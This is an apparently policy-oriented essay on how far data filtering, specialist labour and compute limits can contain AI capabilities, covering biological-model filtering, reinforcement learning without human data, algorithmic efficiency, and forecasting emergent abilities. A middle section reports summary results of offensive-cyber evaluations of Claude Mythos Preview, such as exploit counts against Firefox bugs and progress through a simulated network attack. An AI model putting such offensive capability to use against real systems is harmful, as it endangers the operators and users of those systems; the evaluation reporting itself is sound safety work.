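Evo 2 is a model of DNA, with no textbooks in its training data. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) reports that it learned from 9 trillion DNA base pairs, the "letters" of the genetic code. Its developers left out viruses that can infect human cells. *The time window before biological AI spreads* notes that this made the model worse at modelling the DNA of human viruses and making predictions about them. BioNews reports that when users asked for such sequences, the model produced random DNA. Training on a huge amount of DNA from other organisms had not made up for the missing viruses.

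#### How long the gap lasts

A gap in a model's knowledge helps contain a capability only if it lasts after the model's release. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models withstood more than ten times as much retraining on the removed subject as models given safeguards only after pretraining, though they don't consider this very much in absolute terms. They think a shortage of good data may hold back people who try to restore the knowledge, since even the harmless WMDP material cost more than $200,000 to make. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) found that knowledge excluded from Evo 2 can return rapidly in some cases.

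The filtered language models could also use information they had never learned if it was in the prompt. A model with a search engine can therefore look up some of the facts it lacks. Search helps less when the facts are hard to find or when using them takes practice.

#### Filtering as a rule for developers

These experiments show that models need text from a field to learn its detailed facts. They don't show that governments can control who has the text, since the developers chose to remove it from their own training data. It makes more sense to require companies that release model weights to filter their training data, because they already have the data and could leave some of it out.

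Some AI companies already filter hazardous material from their training data. OpenAI said it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training data of its open-weight model (Fortune, 2025). Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that the big companies could certainly filter but reveal very little about what they do. A regulator would need access to the training data, or to a comparison model, to check that a company had filtered the data well.

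Filtering also removes some abilities better than others. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise facts because these come from a small share of documents. It has worked less well against toxic language, which a model can produce without special knowledge. Skills that draw on material throughout the training data, such as writing code, are probably just as hard to filter out.

### Reinforcement learning with little human help

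Mathematics and programming are the fields where developers have had the most success in replacing human teaching. *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025) describes R1-Zero, an experimental model that DeepSeek trained with RL straight after pretraining, using problems with checkable answers but no worked solutions. This training raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American school students, from 15.6% to 71.0%. When DeepSeek took the most common answer from 64 attempts at each problem, the score was 86.7%.

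R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched languages halfway through. DeepSeek fixed much of this in the released model, R1, by first training it on a few thousand worked examples. Human demonstrations evidently helped make the reasoning readable, but R1-Zero had gotten most of the answers right without them.

People still wrote the problems that R1-Zero was trained on. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao et al., 2025) removed that human contribution too. Its model invented small programming exercises and then tried to solve them. In each exercise, the model had to predict a program's output, find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program to match some examples. A computer ran the program to check the answer.

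The model also earned a reward for setting exercises that were difficult but possible. The reward was 1 − p, where p was the share of attempts that succeeded, or zero if none did. An exercise solved in one of ten attempts earned 0.9, and one solved in nine of ten earned 0.1.

Zhao and colleagues trained a coding model of 7 billion parameters using only exercises about code. Its average score rose more on maths tests, from 23.9 to 39.1, than on programming tests, from 56.6 to 61.6. So practice in one field can improve a model's skill in another, at least when the two are closely related and the model already knows something about both.

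#### Did the model know it already?

Both models had been pretrained on plenty of human mathematics and code, so RL might have brought out existing skills instead of creating new ones. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) examined this by comparing models before and after RL. Each model got many attempts at every problem, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt succeeded.

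The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but with hundreds of attempts the original models caught up and often solved more problems. A model that gets a problem right 2% of the time has a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.98^256) of solving it at least once in 256 tries. If RL raises the success rate to 60%, the model becomes far more useful, but it could already solve the problem before. Rathi and Radford cite this work to support their view that pretraining supplies capabilities and post-training makes them usable.

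Guessing can inflate such results, because a model may reach the short numerical answer to a maths problem by luck, despite faulty reasoning. Longer training also seems to extend what a model can solve. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for over 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks. It then solved some problems that the starting model had failed on every attempt.

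RL can build such skills by making each stage of a solution easier to reach. If a model gets each of a problem's two stages right 1% of the time, it will complete both in only one attempt in 10,000. If easier exercises first raise its success at the first stage to 90%, it will complete both in nearly one attempt in 100, which is often enough for RL to reinforce the full solution.

The two findings are compatible, because a short RL run may mostly make existing skills reliable while a longer one builds on them. Greater reliability matters for safety even when RL adds no new knowledge, because far more people would use an assistant that succeeds 60% of the time than one that succeeds 2% of the time. Controls on specialist tasks can't prevent that improvement if a developer already has a knowledgeable model and a scorer. R1-Zero and Absolute Zero don't show whether RL could replace training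 on a subject's text, because their pretraining data still included mathematics.

### Where Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skill came from

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was strikingly good at breaking into computer systems. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, by members of Anthropic's security team (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026), says that they "did not explicitly train" the model to have this ability. It attributes the ability to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy.

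In one test, models had to turn known bugs in the Firefox browser into working exploits, which are programs that use a bug to attack a computer. The previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find serious vulnerabilities overnight and had a complete exploit by morning. An attacker might therefore also need much less expertise.

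Outside testing also found an improvement. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, tested models on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into and control. The institute estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average, and Mythos Preview completed 22. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. The network had no active defenders and the model paid no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result is weak evidence of how it would perform against well-defended companies.

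A month later, ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reported that Mythos had also finished a second simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts. The first version tested had got stuck on that attack. The later tests showed that a model's hacking ability can improve between major releases, but they did not show what Anthropic had changed.

#### What "explicitly" leaves open

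Anthropic's wording rules out deliberate training in these attacks, but the pretraining data could still have included security manuals, bug reports and published exploits. The model could also have been trained on bug-finding exercises that Anthropic counted as ordinary programming. Outsiders can't tell how much these contributed without seeing the data, and a company has some reason to present a dangerous skill as a by-product.

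The general explanation is still plausible. Finding a bug to fix and finding one to exploit both start with reading the code, guessing where it might fail and running it to check. In the model's system card, Anthropic also reports large gains over Opus 4.6 on many other benchmarks. Better reasoning and more persistence would help with a long attack as well as other long tasks.

Coding data is then an important source of hacking skill, even if nobody labels it as security data. If a government had restricted hacking exercises or stopped security specialists from working for AI companies, it would probably have delayed Mythos Preview's hacking skill only a little. Restricting coding data would interfere with writing software, one of the main commercial uses of AI, and with fixing the vulnerabilities that hackers exploit.

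Developers could also train models to hack directly, with little specialist labour. Many serious bugs make a program read or write memory that it shouldn't, and a standard tool detects this automatically. When Carlini and colleagues used the tool to check 112 Firefox bugs that Opus 4.6 had reported, all of them were real. A similar check could score a model's attempts in an RL environment.

### When a computer can't judge the answer

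Scoring is much harder when the answer is a legal argument, a diagnosis or a plan for a laboratory experiment. Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 tasks, makes 16 attempts at each, and goes through them all ten times. That produces 1.6 million attempts. If a program takes a second to score each one, 1,000 processors can finish in under half an hour. Lawyers spending ten minutes on each attempt would need about 267,000 hours, which would cost about $27 million at $100 an hour.

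Developers can save most of that money by having the lawyer write a marking guide for each task and using another model to apply it. At two hours per guide, 10,000 guides take 20,000 hours and cost $2 million. But RL then rewards whatever the marking model scores highly. If that model gives too much credit for confident writing, the trained model will learn to write confidently, and a lawyer has to notice that the arguments haven't improved. The developer therefore still needs some specialist labour, though far less than before.

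Even with a marking guide for laboratory work, someone has to grow the cells or run the trial to find out whether a new prediction is right, and a larger budget can't make a week-long experiment finish in a second. A simulator could score predictions quickly where scientists understand the process well enough to build an accurate one. Otherwise the developer depends on existing measurements, new experiments or the judgement of specialists.

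Real-world constraints can greatly slow this kind of learning. Transformer cites a case study by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that compares the development of self-driving cars with that of AlphaZero. AlphaZero mastered chess in hours, but self-driving cars have taken decades because safety and practical problems limit how fast each round of learning can go.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, expects better learning methods to overcome much of this difficulty. He thinks a model that can quickly learn law, games and drug discovery will probably have acquired a general way of learning. It might then need only a small sample of human tasks to confirm that the method works in a new field. The way people learn is evidence that this may be possible, since a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice.

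That teenager has also spent years watching traffic and moving through the world, so the 20 hours leave out a lot of relevant experience. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects models to need enormous numbers of examples from human experts to become competent in each field. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy research group GovAI, points out that some of the necessary data doesn't exist. Much of the missing data is know-how that nobody has written down or the results of studies that nobody has run. He thinks this lack of data would slow automated AI research too.

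The experiments support Patel and Reed more strongly on laboratory skills than on facts or programming. Absolute Zero's coding exercises improved a model's maths, but coding skills transfer to maths much more easily than to clinical work. Control over specialist labour and laboratories may therefore delay new biological capabilities more than new hacking ones. It would do less to stop a model from helping with biology that scientists have already published.

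### An experiment to separate the inputs

The filtering experiments removed text from pretraining, while R1-Zero and Absolute Zero reduced human help in post-training. A better test would vary both in the same set of models. Veterinary medicine would suit this test because it is fairly harmless and has both published facts and practical judgements that people need to grade.

A developer would pretrain one model on its full dataset and another on the same number of tokens with veterinary text removed. It would then make two copies of each model and give all four the same general RL in code, maths and office work. It would also train one copy of each model on tasks written and graded by vets.

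| | General RL only | General RL and veterinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Veterinary text included | A | B |
| Veterinary text removed | C | D |

After training, vets would write new questions to test what each copy had learned. If A did as well as B, the specialist tasks would have added nothing. If C did as well as A, general training would have made up for the missing text. If C did badly but D matched A, a developer could replace the text by paying specialists. Testing each copy with and without a search engine would show whether it lacked facts or skill.

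Testing a second subject that a computer can score, such as geometry, would show how much depends on the scorer. To test Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview, the developer could also train a model on ordinary code without any writing about computer security. If that model became nearly as good at finding bugs, the skill would have come from programming and reasoning.

Four pretrained models would cover all this, one trained on every subject and three that each leave one out. At the chip prices and speeds in the earlier example, pretraining models the size of the largest K2-Horizon model would cost about $3 million each, or $12 million in total. Delays, RL and testing would add to that. Training smaller versions of each, with a tenth and a hundredth of the compute, would add about 11% to the pretraining cost and show whether the gaps shrink as models grow.

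A regulator would benefit most from knowing how much extra compute a model needs to make up for a missing subject. Rathi and Radford estimate a factor of 7,000 for pretraining alone. If general RL reduced that factor to three, developers without the subject's data could still get the capability by using three times the compute. If it stayed in the thousands, even the richest developers would find the data very hard to replace.

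## How fast the compute needed for a given capability falls

A developer can usually match last year's models with less compute than they took to train. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute a method needs to reach a given level of capability. If a new method needs a third as much compute as the old one, efficiency has tripled, and training with 10^25 FLOP now gives the capability that used to take 3 × 10^25 FLOP. That larger figure is the developer's effective compute. Most estimates of algorithmic efficiency also include gains from better training data.

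Published estimates suggest that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about 3 to 60 a year. The estimates differ partly because the data are poor and partly because they measure different things.

### Measuring the fall

The most direct method is to pick a level of performance and see how much compute developers needed to reach it each year. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown did this in 2020 for AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012. They rebuilt 15 popular models and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet had fallen 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7x a year.

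Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that this result depends heavily on the target. Early methods can reach an easy target with a little more compute, so better methods seem to matter little. But early methods might need almost unlimited compute to reach a hard target, so better methods seem to explain nearly everything.

For language models, the standard estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). It starts with a scaling law:

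L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is log-perplexity, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that no model can remove, and the other letters are constants. The paper represents better methods by letting the "effective" values of N and D grow exponentially with time, so a newer model behaves as if it were larger and trained on more text. When fitted to hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023, the formula implies that the compute needed for a given log-perplexity halved about every eight months. That is a reduction of close to 3x a year, or about 22,000-fold over the whole period.

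The formula assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any one time, which is clearly false. Anson Ho, the paper's first author, says in Epoch AI's newsletter that Parker Whitfill's critique of this assumption is potentially devastating, because true growth might be up to nine times slower. With updated data, the 95% confidence interval is 1.5x to 64x a year.

The 2024 paper also covers only pretraining, and few people care about log-perplexity for its own sake. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into one scale of capability. They then separated the effect of compute from the effect of better methods:

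capability = k × ln(compute) + b

Models in the same family share a training recipe and differ mainly in size, so comparing them shows how much capability extra compute buys. That is k. Whatever improvement compute can't explain goes into b. Across three generations of Meta's Llama models, k averaged 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of:

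e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The weak point is k, which is estimated from only 12 models. Estimating it from Llama 2 alone gives 4x a year, and from Llama 3.1 alone, 20x. The less capability extra compute appears to add, the more of the progress the calculation attributes to better methods. The full range is 1x to 50x a year.

Ho's current best guess is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about 10x a year, counting all training compute, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2x and 50x. He adds that his guess could easily change.

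### Leading and catching up

Pacing depends mostly on progress at the frontier, meaning how much the best models would improve through better methods if the leaders' compute stayed the same. Containment depends mostly on catching up, meaning how quickly other developers can match what the leaders have already done.

Frontier progress is hard to measure because measuring it requires knowing what old methods would have achieved with far more compute, and usually nobody has tried. Catching up is easier to measure, since release dates, test scores and estimates of training compute are enough.

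Catching up is probably also faster. Once a capable model exists, other developers can use it to generate training data or distil it into a smaller one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. This doesn't help the leader much. Ho notes that if nobody has trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, distillation reduces the compute needed for existing capabilities but doesn't produce higher capabilities with 10^25 FLOP. Followers also know that the goal is reachable, and sometimes how the leader reached it.

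*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tries to measure directly how fast the compute needed to match an earlier model's capability falls. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI. Its author, Aaron Scher, grouped models released between 2023 and 2025 by their scores on an index of ten tests. For each score level, he fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them. On the median line, the compute needed fell 16x a year. An average weighted by how much he trusted each level gave 57x, which he rounds to 60x.

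For example, the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B. The newer model beat the older one with roughly a tenth of the training compute, equivalent to the training compute requirement falling about 40-fold a year. But it reasons at length before answering, so it needs more compute to run, which offsets some of the saving in training.

The 60x figure depends heavily on one score level, where the compute needed appears to fall 30,000-fold a year. Without it, Scher's weighted average would be about 25x. The line for this level starts with xAI's Grok 3, which used an enormous amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with far less. Nobody had improved the methods that much in a week, so the gap must mostly reflect differences between the companies.

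Newer models may also do well partly because developers increasingly train for the tests. Scher's overall estimate is 20x a year, with an 80% chance that the rate is between 2x and 200x. A reader who thought Scher's method unreliable still predicted that the compute needed to reach one score level would fall 13-fold over the following year. A reasonable guess is therefore that the compute needed to catch up to an existing capability falls ten- to twentyfold a year, though the evidence doesn't rule out a much slower rate.

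### How long a fixed threshold lasts

Suppose a capability takes C FLOP to reach today, a law sets its line at T, and the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year. The capability drops below the line after:

years = log(C / T) / log(r)

For a capability that costs 10^26 FLOP today and a line at 10^25, the various rates give:

| Fall per year | Time to halve | Years until it costs 10^25 FLOP | Cost after two years |
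|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 7.6 months | 2.1 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 6x | 4.6 months | 1.3 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 16x | 3.0 months | 0.8 | 3.9 × 10^23 |
| 60x | 2.0 months | 0.6 | 2.8 × 10^22 |

The 10,000 chips in the earlier worked example would need about 290 days to deliver 10^26 FLOP, and 29 days to deliver 10^25. If the compute needed for a capability fell 3x a year, a legislature might manage to revise the threshold in time, but at 16x a year the compute needed would be below the threshold in ten months.

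Lawmakers could write a falling threshold into the law from the start. It would have to fall tenfold every 2.1 years to keep covering the same capability, even at the slowest rate in the table. But nobody knows the right rate. If the threshold fell 3x a year while the compute needed fell 16x a year, the threshold would be 28 times too high after two years.

All these calculations assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls at a steady rate, and at the same rate for large and small models. The best evidence on the sources of past gains suggests that neither assumption is true.

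### Two changes that account for most of the gain

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain. They began with ablations, changing one part of a system at a time to see how much it contributes. They replaced parts of a modern but tiny Transformer (3.6 million parameters) with older versions and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same log-perplexity.

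Few of the parts mattered much:

- The way the network rescales numbers between its layers saved the most, a factor of 1.87.
- The modern rule for adjusting weights during training saved a factor of 1.67.
- The modern way of marking each token's position saved a factor of 1.44.
- A newer mathematical function inside each layer saved a factor of 1.17.
- Changes to the schedule of learning rates saved less than 5%.

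Even these figures overstate the total, because the savings overlap. Multiplying the individual savings from four changes made since 2017 gives a 3.55-fold gain, but reverting all four together increased the compute needed by a factor of only 1.33. All the changes tested added up to a 7.9-fold gain over the LSTM, the standard design before the Transformer. Adding published estimates for mixtures of experts, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens brought the gain to about 76-fold, which still left a factor of about 290 unexplained.

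#### From the LSTM to the Transformer

Gundlach and colleagues suspected that some inventions save more compute as models grow. To test this, they compared LSTMs with Transformers. An LSTM reads a text one token at a time and keeps a memory of what came before, while a Transformer can compare all the tokens in a passage directly. They trained both at many sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and plotted log-perplexity against compute.

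Above the minimum that no model can beat, the LSTM's error fell in proportion to C^−0.067, where C is training compute. For a Transformer built roughly as in 2017 it fell as C^−0.089. The exponents look similar, but the difference adds up. To match a Transformer trained with C FLOP, an LSTM needs compute proportional to:

C^(0.089 / 0.067) ≈ C^1.33

The Transformer's advantage is the ratio between the two, so it grows as C^0.33 and slightly more than doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. In the experiments, the advantage of the fully modern version rose from 7.9x at an easy target to 29x at a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it was about 77x at the amounts of compute developers used in 2017.

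By contrast, the 2017-style Transformer improved with scale almost as fast as the modern one. The later refinements helped by about the same modest factor at every size tested.

#### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

The other change is in how developers divide their compute between a bigger model and more text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised using most of any increase to make the model bigger. Under their rule, a developer with ten times the compute would make the model about 5.4 times larger and train it on only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind showed with a model called Chinchilla that, for the same increase in compute, the model and the text should each grow about 3.2 times.

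As a developer following the older rule scaled up, it would build models that were increasingly too large for their training data, and so waste more compute. At 2023 levels of compute, switching to the newer rule cuts the compute needed by a factor of 3.7. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this figure from published formulas rather than by experiment, and they note that nobody knows how many developers followed the older rule.

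#### An extrapolation over five orders of magnitude

They then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023. Going from the LSTM to a Transformer under the older sizing rule gives a factor of 352, the new rule gives 3.7, and everything else gives 2.6. Multiplied together, these make a gain of about 3,360-fold. The first two account for about 1,309 of it. Because the gains multiply, the fair way to divide the credit is by logarithms:

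log(1,309) / log(3,360) ≈ 88%

The total is still 6.5 times smaller than the 2024 paper's 22,000. Better data, which Gundlach and colleagues didn't test, could account for some of the difference.

The 88% depends on a long extrapolation. The LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP each, so the curve has to hold for another five orders of magnitude. Narrowing or widening the gap between the two slopes by 25% would change the total gain to 485-fold or 35,860-fold, respectively, even with the curve fixed to the measured value at 10^16 FLOP. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale Transformers and hardly any time learning how to scale LSTMs, so a well-tuned LSTM might do better than the ones tested.

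The exact percentage is therefore not very reliable. The claim that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale is better supported, because the experiments measured it directly. The two changes also still accounted for most of the gain in all of these variations.

### Will today's capabilities keep getting cheaper?

If most of the historical gain came from two changes, the 3x rate is a poor guide to future gains, because developers have already adopted both and can't get the same savings again.

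Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) uses an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' figures to estimate how fast efficiency would have grown if developers had never used more than 10^18 FLOP. It would have grown roughly 1.9x a year, doubling about every 13 months instead of every seven. At that rate, the compute needed for a given capability would take 3.6 years to fall from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP. Most of this slower growth came from the Transformer, so the fall would take longer without another invention of that size.

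Yet every model in Scher's data appeared in 2023 or later, when the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule were already well known, and the compute needed still fell quickly. Something else must have caused that fall. Likely causes are better data, distillation, reasoning and other post-training.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the effect of data separately. They chose one published model recipe and one public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on the combinations with up to 10^19 FLOP. The newest text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12 compared with the oldest, and the newest recipe reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Using both reduced it by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over the six years.

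This estimate of 1.57x a year is well below 3x. A low figure is unsurprising because the models were small, the tests were mostly easy multiple-choice questions, and the experiment left out synthetic data and RL. Careful filtering may also matter less for a large model, which has room to learn from both mediocre and good text. At 1.57x a year, the compute needed would take about five years to fall from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP.

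The source of a gain affects how easily it can be controlled. A small developer can benefit immediately from text that someone has already cleaned and published, without a frontier-sized training run, but can't benefit as easily from methods that depend on scale.

### Small developers and the search for better methods

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better methods may have reduced the compute needed at 10^16 FLOP by a factor of only about 20 over the whole period. Chips following Moore's law would have improved 32-fold in ten years. The smallest developers may therefore have gained less from better methods than from better hardware, while developers at the frontier gained a thousandfold or more from better methods alone.

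Small developers are also at a disadvantage in finding new methods. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson 2025, for Epoch AI) separates advances that help at any scale from those that help only with a lot of compute. Josephson's team tested several advances on a model with about 165 million parameters. Three that work at any scale together cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.5. He estimates that the Transformer cuts it by a factor of 10 to 50 or more at large scale.

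Researchers could easily have overlooked the value of multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs when it relates tokens to one another. They introduced it in 2019 and tested it mainly on small models, where memory was rarely a problem, so it seemed to offer little. It became valuable as models grew, and developers used it in several large ones.

Josephson guesses that compute-dependent advances account for about 99% of the total historical gain. He concludes that hardware restrictions would slow the discovery of new methods but not stop it, since advances like the three he tested would continue.

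Tom Davidson objects that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that methods have kept improving even though only a few companies can afford frontier runs. Josephson fairly replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company may use hundreds of advanced chips, far more than an independent researcher has. But Gundlach and colleagues' own work supports Davidson to some extent. They detected the Transformer's steeper slope in three days on eight older Nvidia chips, although they knew which design to test. Someone searching among hundreds of unproven ideas would need many more runs.

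One proposed treaty would limit training runs to 10^24 FLOP and also restrict research into better methods, partly because of the 3x trend. Forethought argues that if much of that trend came from growing compute, a limit on training runs would also slow the gains from better methods, so governments would have less need to restrict research. It adds that restricting research while letting compute grow would work badly, because larger runs make good ideas easier to spot. For example, with today's compute, even a clumsy first attempt at a Transformer would obviously beat an LSTM.

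This argument is strongest for pretraining. Forethought suspects that RL also works better at scale, since weak models rarely succeed at hard tasks, but nobody has measured the effect as cleanly.

### Which aims of control survive

Better methods have two effects. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) distinguished them for data, and Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) applied them to compute in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. The access effect is that more developers can afford a given capability. The performance effect is that a developer with a fixed budget can train a better model, so the largest developers tend to reach each new capability first.

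Suppose a capability would take 10^27 FLOP with today's methods, and the leader can use 10^26 FLOP while a smaller rival can use 10^25. If better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of 6 each year, the leader reaches the capability in 1.3 years. The rival then needs a further tenfold reduction, which takes another 1.3 years at the same rate. If the rival can learn from the leader's model and the compute it needs falls by a factor of 16 each year, that reduction takes only ten months.

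A fixed limit on compute only delays a capability, because the compute needed to reach it eventually falls below the limit. The rate of this fall is disputed, so a limit set at a tenth of the compute now needed could delay the capability by as little as seven months or as much as five years.

Freezing training compute could slow AI progress without stopping it. Ho and colleagues estimate that frontier capability has risen by 0.55 units a year on their scale, roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Better methods alone would still add about 0.3 units a year, so a freeze would cut the pace by a little under half. The estimate for methods ranges from 0.1 to 0.5 units, however, so the cut could be large or almost negligible. If the gains from methods depend on growing compute, the freeze would slow progress more than this estimate implies.

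A compute threshold can also still give early warning of a capability, but only when the first developers reach it. As long as the largest runs reach it first, a regulator can watch a few companies to learn what smaller ones may be able to do a year or two later. A fixed threshold does not alert the regulator when those smaller developers catch up, because their runs may be well below it. And if someone with little compute finds a far better method first, as Byrnes expects, watching the largest runs will give no warning.

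## Can a jump in capability be foreseen from training?

A developer can forecast a model's log-perplexity quite accurately before training it. If capability could be predicted from log-perplexity, regulators could foresee a dangerous jump and demand precautions before training began. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on this idea. OpenAI's own figures partly support it, but they also cover almost three years in which the company's models improved greatly while their log-perplexity barely changed.

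### What the scaling formula forecasts

The scaling law in the previous section takes its form from DeepMind's 2022 work on Chinchilla:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is log-perplexity, and E is the part that no model can remove, because what people write next is partly unpredictable. The second term is the penalty for having only N parameters, and the third is the penalty for training on only D tokens. Both penalties shrink as N and D grow, but more and more slowly.

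DeepMind's team estimated E at 1.69, A at 406.4, B at 410.7, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28. For the earlier worked example, with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the formula gives:

L = 1.69 + 0.074 + 0.084 ≈ 1.85

L would fall to about 1.80 with ten times the compute, split evenly between a bigger model and more text. Developers fit curves like this to small training runs and extend them to large ones. OpenAI reported that it had predicted GPT-4's final error from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.

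The forecast is for the average error over every token in the test text, and most tokens are easy or unimportant. Suppose a 1,000-token program works only if one particular token is right. If a better model gives the correct token a 50% probability instead of 1%, the program works half the time instead of almost never. But the total error falls by ln 50, or about 3.9, which is only 0.004 per token.

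Liu (2024), in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, explains a method devised by Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu that attempts to infer a model's skill from its error. It treats the avoidable error, L − E, as the evidence that each token gives a judge trying to tell the model's writing from a person's. In the example above, that is about 0.16 per token. A judge who wants odds of 100 to 1 needs total evidence of ln 100, or 4.6, and must therefore read about 29 tokens. To produce a scientific paper that passed as human work, a model would need a far smaller avoidable error, and Liu calculated that training it would cost about 200 years of global GDP.

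The cost of training a model to write exactly like a scientist is a poor guide to when AI will be useful in science, because a model needn't write that way to solve a scientific problem. OpenAI says its models already produce groundbreaking mathematics at a tiny fraction of that cost.

### Abilities that appeared suddenly

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected dozens of tasks on which small models scored about as well as guessing and larger ones suddenly did much better. They called an ability emergent if larger models had it and smaller ones didn't, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. The smaller versions of GPT-3, for example, could hardly add three-digit numbers, but the version with 13 billion parameters began to manage it.

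Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right 50% of the time succeeds in 0.1% of attempts. At 80% per token it succeeds in 11%, and at 95% it succeeds in 60%. The model improves steadily, but its score stays near zero and then shoots up. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit, most of the jumps turned into smooth curves.

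This explains many of the jumps, but it doesn't make them harmless. An exploit that is 95% correct usually doesn't work, so the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters for safety. The AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview on a 32-step simulated attack. If every step were equally hard and allowed only one try, a model that completed each step 90% of the time would finish the whole attack in 3% of attempts. At 98% per step, it would finish in 52%. A regulator who tracked success on each step could foresee this jump, provided someone had thought to test for that kind of attack.

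Later work partly supported both sides. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that models of different sizes did about equally well on tests when they had the same log-perplexity, a measure of error in predicting text. On some tests, though, all the models did no better than guessing until this error fell below a certain level, even with smoother scoring. Error was therefore a better guide to ability than size, but researchers learned where the critical level was only after models had passed it.

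Charlie Snell and colleagues (2024) found a partial solution in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*. Fine-tuning a small model on a task makes the ability to do it appear earlier. In some cases this let them predict whether the ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much compute. That could give a regulator useful warning of a known danger, but somebody would still have to choose which task to test.

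### Pachocki's case for perplexity

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (OpenAI, 22 November 2026), Pachocki argues that prompting, fine-tuning and RL mostly harness intelligence that comes from a simpler process, training a model to predict a huge body of data. In his account, pretraining creates the AI and its hard-to-predict abilities, and later methods draw out the ones developers want.

Predicting text well can require a lot of understanding. If a file of code defines a function and then checks its result, a model can reliably predict the expected result only by working out what the function does. Pachocki also calls the model a compressor, because someone who can predict most of a text needs to store only the parts they can't predict.

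OpenAI measures log-perplexity on a fixed sample of its own code that it keeps out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Pachocki links these values to new abilities:

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Model | Abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 2.7 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 2.5 | GPT-4 | Useful step-by-step reasoning in writing |
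| Below 0.8 | Below 2.2 | Recent models | "Transformative" skills in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 2.1 | A recent model he doesn't name | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| About 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Future models | Further transformative skills, not yet known |

The second column assumes natural logarithms, the usual choice. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so GPT-3.5 was in effect choosing between about 2.7. The step from 0.76 to the top of Pachocki's window is 0.06, a little smaller than the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

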